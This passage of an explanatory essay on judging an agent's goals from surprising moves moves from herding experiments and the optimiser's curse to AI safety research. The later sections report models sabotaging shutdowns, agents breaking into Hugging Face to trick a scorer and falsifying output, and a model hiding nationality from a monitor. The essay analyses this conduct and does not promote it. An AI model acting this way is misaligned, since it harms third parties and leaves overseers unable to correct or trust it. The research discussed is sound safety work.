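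Practice may remove most of the bias. In *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (2012), March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer collected nearly 20,000 decisions in an experiment that gave participants many situations to learn from. The participants' tendency to favour their own ball almost vanished.

People also find some histories harder to read than others. Weizsäcker's web appendix shows that people late in the sequence learn fairly quickly from earlier choices that all agree. When the earlier choices are mixed, people who should go against their own ball do so much less often. An unexpected choice that breaks a herd leaves an observer with a mixed history of this kind. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues dispute the reason for the difference. In their analysis, people do better after unanimous choices because those choices are stronger evidence, not because they are easier to interpret.

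People make the opposite error in long herds. In *Fragility of information cascades*, Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2009) had one group guess which urn was in use by drawing balls that indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. A better-informed group then saw those guesses and drew balls that were right four times in five. In theory, everyone in a herd after the first couple of people is only copying, so a long herd is no better evidence than a short one. A better-informed person with a contrary ball should therefore always break it. Only a third did, and only 15 per cent did after five or more identical guesses. Participants' reported confidence in the herd's urn grew with every extra guess.

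These participants were partly right, because people don't copy as reliably as the theory assumes. In the less-informed group, participants whose ball contradicted the herd followed the herd only about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose that 5 per cent of people go against the evidence when their ball agrees with it, and that the second person follows a ball that contradicts the first guess 85 per cent of the time. Two identical guesses then favour an urn by about 3 to 1, and each further identical guess multiplies the odds by about 1.1. Five guesses bring the odds to about 4.1 to 1, which just outweighs a ball that favours the other urn by 4 to 1. It was therefore reasonable to follow a herd of five but a mistake to follow a herd of two or three, as better-informed participants often did.

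People tend to revise too little when a few choices, or mixed ones, contradict their own evidence, and too much when they treat a line of followers as if each had judged independently. An observer who sees one unexpected move is in the first situation, because she has a single choice to weigh against her own analysis of the position. But in most of these experiments, the other people were no better informed than the participants. An amateur watching Deep Blue has much better reason to defer, and a bias measured among equals may be smaller or larger when the observer knows that the agent is stronger than she is.

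## Does the move show that the agent is right, or that it wants something else?

An amateur who defers to Deep Blue assumes that its value estimates are accurate and that it is trying to win. Its choice of a move proves neither. The estimates may be wrong, and if she has misunderstood its goals, a move that it correctly judges to serve them can still be bad for her.

### From the estimate to the truth

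Suppose the agent's value estimate equals the true value plus an independent error that averages zero, and that both are normally distributed as far as the observer knows. She should then apply only a fraction k of her revision to the true value:

k = variance of the true value / (variance of the true value + variance of the agent's error)

These variances describe her uncertainty before the move. If she is mostly unsure about the true value, a high estimate probably means a good move, and k is close to 1. If she is mostly unsure about the agent's errors, a high estimate probably means the agent has overrated the move, and k is close to 0.

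In the earlier example of two moves with normal errors, her estimate of Deep Blue's rating for the unlikely move rose by 1.32 when Deep Blue played it. With k = 0.8, she should raise her estimate of the move's true value by only 1.06. Her estimate of the favourite's true value falls by the same amount, from 2 to 0.94. So she should think the chosen move is about 0.1 points better than the favourite, although Deep Blue probably rated it about 0.64 points higher.

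If k is below about 0.76, she should still believe the favourite was the better move, because Deep Blue's choice improves her opinion of the unlikely move too little to outweigh what she already knew. An agent that had taken her knowledge into account would not have played the unlikely move on such weak evidence.

### The optimiser's curse

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overrated, even if its errors average zero over all its options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and argued that decision analysts did not appreciate it enough.

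*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which someone evaluates three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average, with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that alternative should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because a clearly better option doesn't need a lucky error to come first. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figures for this shrinkage after finding a mistake in their simulation, but the pattern remained.

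On average, the agent overestimates its chosen move most when the choice surprises the observer. With k = 0.8, the agent's estimate exceeds the move's true value by an average of 0.26 when it plays the unlikely move and 0.02 when it plays the favourite.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayes' rule before acting on them. With normal errors, this pulls each estimate towards the value such options usually have, keeping only a fraction k of the difference. In the example of the three alternatives, the true values don't vary, so k is zero and all the corrected estimates are zero. In practice, the decision maker has to estimate k. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate from a group of options how much their true values vary.

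The correction can also change which option an agent chooses. Suppose the usual value is zero, and an agent's first estimates are 5 for option A and 3 for option B. If its estimate for A is unreliable (k = 0.4) and its estimate for B is reliable (k = 0.9), the corrected values are 2 for A and 2.7 for B, so it should choose B. Someone who had seen only the first estimates would be surprised by this choice.

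An observer shouldn't discount an estimate that the agent has already corrected. If the agent first rated a move at 5 and lowered this to 4 because its k was 0.8, multiplying by 0.8 again would give 3.2, which is too low. The corrected estimate is what the agent expects the move to be worth, given everything it knows. If that includes everything the observer knows, she should apply her whole revision to the true value.

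Arbital calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict the direction of the agent's errors. If the observer could tell that the agent had overestimated something by 10 per cent, the agent could follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate. One reader turned this into a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task, by assuming that it never keeps a bias it knows about and that it is better than people at predicting its own errors. The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, which can fail for an agent that is superhuman only within one game, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

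### Good for whom?

The agent's value estimates depend on its own goals. If Deep Blue is the amateur's opponent, a sacrifice that is 1.06 points better for Deep Blue than she thought is 1.06 points worse for her. If it is her adviser, the sacrifice is 1.06 points better for her. If she thinks it is equally likely to be working for her or against her, learning this doesn't change what she expects for herself.

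The move may also change her mind about which side the agent is on. Suppose a stranger watching her game whispers that she should give up her bishop. Before he spoke, she was 90 per cent sure that he wanted her to win. A stranger who wanted her to win would suggest such an odd-looking move once in 100 times, and a prankster would suggest it once in 10. His suggestion therefore lowers the chance that he is on her side to 47 per cent.

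An observer can also misread the goal of an agent that isn't hostile, as the commentators did when they judged AlphaGo's move 167 by points.

### One turn, three explanations

In chess, the observer at least knows what the agent is supposed to want. A driver's goal is less certain. Suppose the visitor from the earlier example is on his way to the airport when his friend turns left, although the sign for the airport points right. The visitor considers three explanations:

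- **Belief.** The friend thinks the usual road is blocked.
- **Goal.** The friend is going somewhere else, perhaps to a surprise party.
- **Mistake.** The friend meant to turn right.

Before the turn, he thought there was an 8 per cent chance that the friend believed the road was blocked, a 2 per cent chance that the friend was heading somewhere else, and a 90 per cent chance that the trip was ordinary. The friend would turn left half the time in the first two cases, and 1 per cent of the time by accident in the third. Multiplying gives 0.04 for a different belief, 0.01 for a different goal and 0.009 for a mistake. Rescaled to add up to 100 per cent, these become 68, 17 and 15 per cent.

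He then watches to see whether the friend turns round at the next opportunity, which he thinks is 80 per cent likely if the turn was a mistake and 5 per cent likely otherwise. If the friend drives on, he can say that his phone shows the usual road is clear. He expects an 80 per cent chance that the friend will then turn back if the cause was a mistake or a false belief, and a 10 per cent chance if the friend has another destination.

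| What the visitor has observed | Belief | Goal | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend turns left | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| The friend then turns round at the next opportunity | 21% | 5% | 74% |
| The friend drives on instead | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| The friend drives on, but turns back on hearing that the road is clear | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| The friend drives on even after hearing this | 46% | 52% | 2% |

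Driving on nearly rules out a mistake, but a different belief remains four times as likely as a different goal, because the friend would have driven on in either case. Only the friend's response to the news about the road can help the visitor tell those two apart. Even then, the visitor can't be sure, because a friend who keeps driving may have another destination or may not trust the phone.

### What behaviour cannot settle

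Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores what the agent does, and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse problem is to work out the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed algorithms for this in 2000. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), early researchers looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

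In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian version. The observer starts with a probability for every possible reward function and raises the probability of those that make the observed actions likely. They assume that the logit rule gives the probability of each action, with the action's long-run reward in place of the observer's expectation. A small β now means that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Here the observer infers the agent's goal, whereas the chess observer knew the goal and inferred the agent's value estimates.

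The logit rule assumes that mistakes are independent, but people often repeat the same one. Suppose someone buys a doughnut for lunch five days running, and an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that he values the doughnut one point more or one point less than the salad. With β = 1, each doughnut purchase is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely if he values the doughnut more, so after five days the odds are 148 to 1 that he does. If he prefers the salad but gives in to the same temptation every day, the observer will be almost certain of something false. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes mislead methods of this kind.

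An obvious remedy is to infer the agent's weaknesses along with its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. For example, all of these explanations fit every move that Deep Blue has ever made:

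- It wants to win and is good at choosing moves.
- It wants to lose and always makes the worst choice for that purpose.
- It has no goal and would make the same moves whatever it wanted.
- Its only goal is to make exactly the moves it makes.

Watching more games wouldn't help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and the explanations still fit equally well.

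Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't help either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The explanations with no goal, or with a goal that merely copies the behaviour, are among the shortest because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second explanation, adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, since it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this last point informally and call it a conjecture.

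An observer who only wants to predict the agent's next move can ignore the problem, because all these explanations lead to the same predictions. The problem matters if she wants to judge whether the move was a mistake, or to help the agent, since a helper who believed the second explanation would help Deep Blue lose.

### Assumptions, experiments and records

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The visitor, for instance, assumed that friends seldom take people to the wrong place on purpose, that drivers correct mistakes when they notice them, and that news about a road changes plans that depend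 on it.

Given such assumptions, an observer can learn a lot by varying the situation. Telling the friend about the road worked because it changed what the friend believed but not where the friend wanted to go. The experiment with the lamp and the blanket varied the situation for infants by changing what the adult could do.

An observer can also look for a record of how the agent made its decision. The log from Deep Blue's second game against Kasparov showed why the machine had rejected the queen move, and its designers knew what they had built it to maximise. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't rule out learning a goal from such a record, although the observer still has to interpret the record correctly. This is harder with language models, because developers don't write a model's goals into it line by line, and the reasoning a model writes out before it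 acts may not be what produces the action.

### Why some AI models avoid being shut down

Researchers who test AI models sometimes see one do something alarming, such as deleting material that could lead to restrictions on the model. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports two criticisms of this work. The first is that the researchers search for such behaviour, so their results don't show how common it is. The second is that the behaviour often has a harmless explanation.

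Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a related criticism in 2025. They likened research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had relied too much on anecdotes and been too quick to see human traits in the animals, and that the AI research risked repeating both errors.

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. They had also been told to finish the problems, which they could not do once the machine was off, so they may have been following that instruction rather than trying to survive, as an observer might conclude.

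Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tried to separate these explanations by changing the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted how often the model immediately took the action that would trigger the shutdown. Even a brief look at the files first counted as resistance.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
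|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

If the model had resisted because it wanted to survive, the threat to wipe it should have brought the resistance back. Its written reasoning also supported the other explanation. In the version where it complied 84 per cent of the time, whenever it didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions.

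Google DeepMind's team doesn't claim to have ruled out self-preservation. A model that resists on average once in 1,000 runs would still have a 37 per cent chance of complying in all 1,000. The model also often suspected a test. In 89 per cent of the runs where it got the advance warning and didn't comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. A model that doesn't believe anyone will wipe it has no reason to resist, so its compliance is weak evidence about what it would do under a real threat.

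Palisade had less success with clearer instructions. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that they reduced the resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models still often disrupted the shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that, in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, the behaviour depended on the wording and position of the instruction. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer wording in its own setup and found that it worked less well than the team's own wording. The team took this as further evidence that the behaviour depends on details of the instructions rather than on a strong drive to survive.

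A critic replied in the comments that this misses the danger. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent may avoid being shut down without valuing survival for its own sake. Clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write one for every such case. One of the investigators answered that resisting shutdown to finish the present task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gave little evidence of such a tendency. The critic thought the difference unimportant, because an agent that can work out that a shutdown would stop this task can work out the same about any other task.

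The investigator and the critic disagree mainly about what will happen in other situations. The experiment supports the investigator's account of why these models resisted. The critic's prediction concerns later models given longer tasks and less explicit instructions, so it needs separate tests.

### Asking the agent, and changing its circumstances

Other researchers have turned this kind of investigation into a general method. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that alarming behaviour is not enough to show bad intentions, since confusion can also cause it. The researchers built six test environments, listed possible explanations for each case, and then tested them. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an article about this work, they say that by far the best test was to change the prompt or the environment carefully and see whether the behaviour changed. For instance, when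 the model DeepSeek R1 deceived someone in one case, they traced the deception to its wanting to stay consistent with a record of its earlier actions, which the researchers had made up.

It is hard to know how a change to the prompt affects a model. Telling it that shutdown takes priority may clear up a confusion or override a goal. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that a badly designed test may contain conflicting instructions or hints that are enough to explain the behaviour. Investigators then learn about the flaw in the test but little about the model's motives.

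Asking the model is less reliable. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that?* points to a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When the researchers continued the same conversation and asked whether this was legitimate, the model said yes 80 per cent of the time. When they showed it the whole record outside that conversation and asked the same question, it never said yes. The researchers call this rationalisation. The reader doubts that the model has one fixed motive to report. If it doesn't, the question of what it "really" wanted may have no single answer.

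### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, read the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Someone who knew only about the break-in might assume that they wanted to steal the answers to their tests.

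Many of the agents had accidentally been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to get the right answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they got it. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up that check. The agents' goal and a false belief therefore both contributed to the attack. If they had known how their work would be scored, they could have submitted their answers without breaking in anywhere. They valued the attack highly because of this error, so an observer who took their high estimate as evidence that the attack was useful to them would have been wrong.

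The agents did not think the attack was allowed. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. An observer can therefore rule out one innocent explanation, that they misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

The evidence about the agents' motives is imprecise. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. The investigators found that such models made errors and sometimes described the agents too charitably. At least 7 per cent of the records they examined contained output the agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents seemed uninterested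 in disguising their written reasoning, though METR was not sure why, so this reasoning is better evidence than the actions they reported.

METR could not test what the agents would have done in other circumstances, because the main model was no longer available to query. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have gone further under different conditions, and whether particular parts of their training caused the behaviour. Both questions were outside the agreed scope of this investigation. Without such tests, an observer can learn a good deal from the agents' reasoning about what they wanted that week, but much less about what they would want elsewhere.

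### Rewarding only what an overseer approves in advance

Investigating a surprising action takes time, and the harm may already be done. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a way to train agents so that they have less reason to take actions nobody understands. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. The paper points out that move 37 was good because the reward in Go is exactly right, since a player either wins or loses. When the reward may contain errors, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or may exploit an error. This resembles the optimiser's curse, since training that searches through many strategies tends to find the ones that the reward overrates.

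In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action with the highest total of

immediate reward + expected future rewards

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. Because later rewards no longer count towards an earlier action, training gives the agent no reason to set up a trick that earns reward several steps later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

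Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. In another setting, a simulated agent could block a camera to score twice for a job it was supposed to do once. It learned to do this under ordinary training with a long enough planning horizon, but not under MONA.

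The remaining experiment shows why an observer shouldn't rely only on what a model writes. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary whether to approve the loan. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The decisions of the model trained with MONA hardly did.

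The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on what a separate, fixed copy of the decision maker did with the summary, the model again learned to hide nationality in the summary. MONA also can't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. Nor would it remove unwanted goals that an agent may have acquired in some other way.

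The main drawback of MONA is that the agent loses some good moves that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. But the overseer can approve a move without having thought of it. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might not have thought of running cold river water over its surfaces, but could have seen why it would work. The same person would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. With that person as overseer, an agent trained with MONA could learn to propose the river water but would have no reason to propose the air conditioner.

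The running example with moves A, B and C gives a rough idea of how much is lost by approving only expected moves. If an overseer with the observer's expectations approves only A, the agent achieves 3 on average, compared with 3.35 for an unrestricted optimiser whose estimates are accurate. The difference comes from the 29 per cent of cases in which B or C is really better than A, by about 1.2 points on average. Now suppose that some of these unexpected choices exploit an error in the reward instead, and that each of those leaves the overseer 10 points worse off. The restriction is then worth having if more than about 11 per cent of the unexpected choices are of this kind. If the loss is 100 points each time, the threshold falls to about 1.2 per cent.

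Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and better monitoring seemed enough. They intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.
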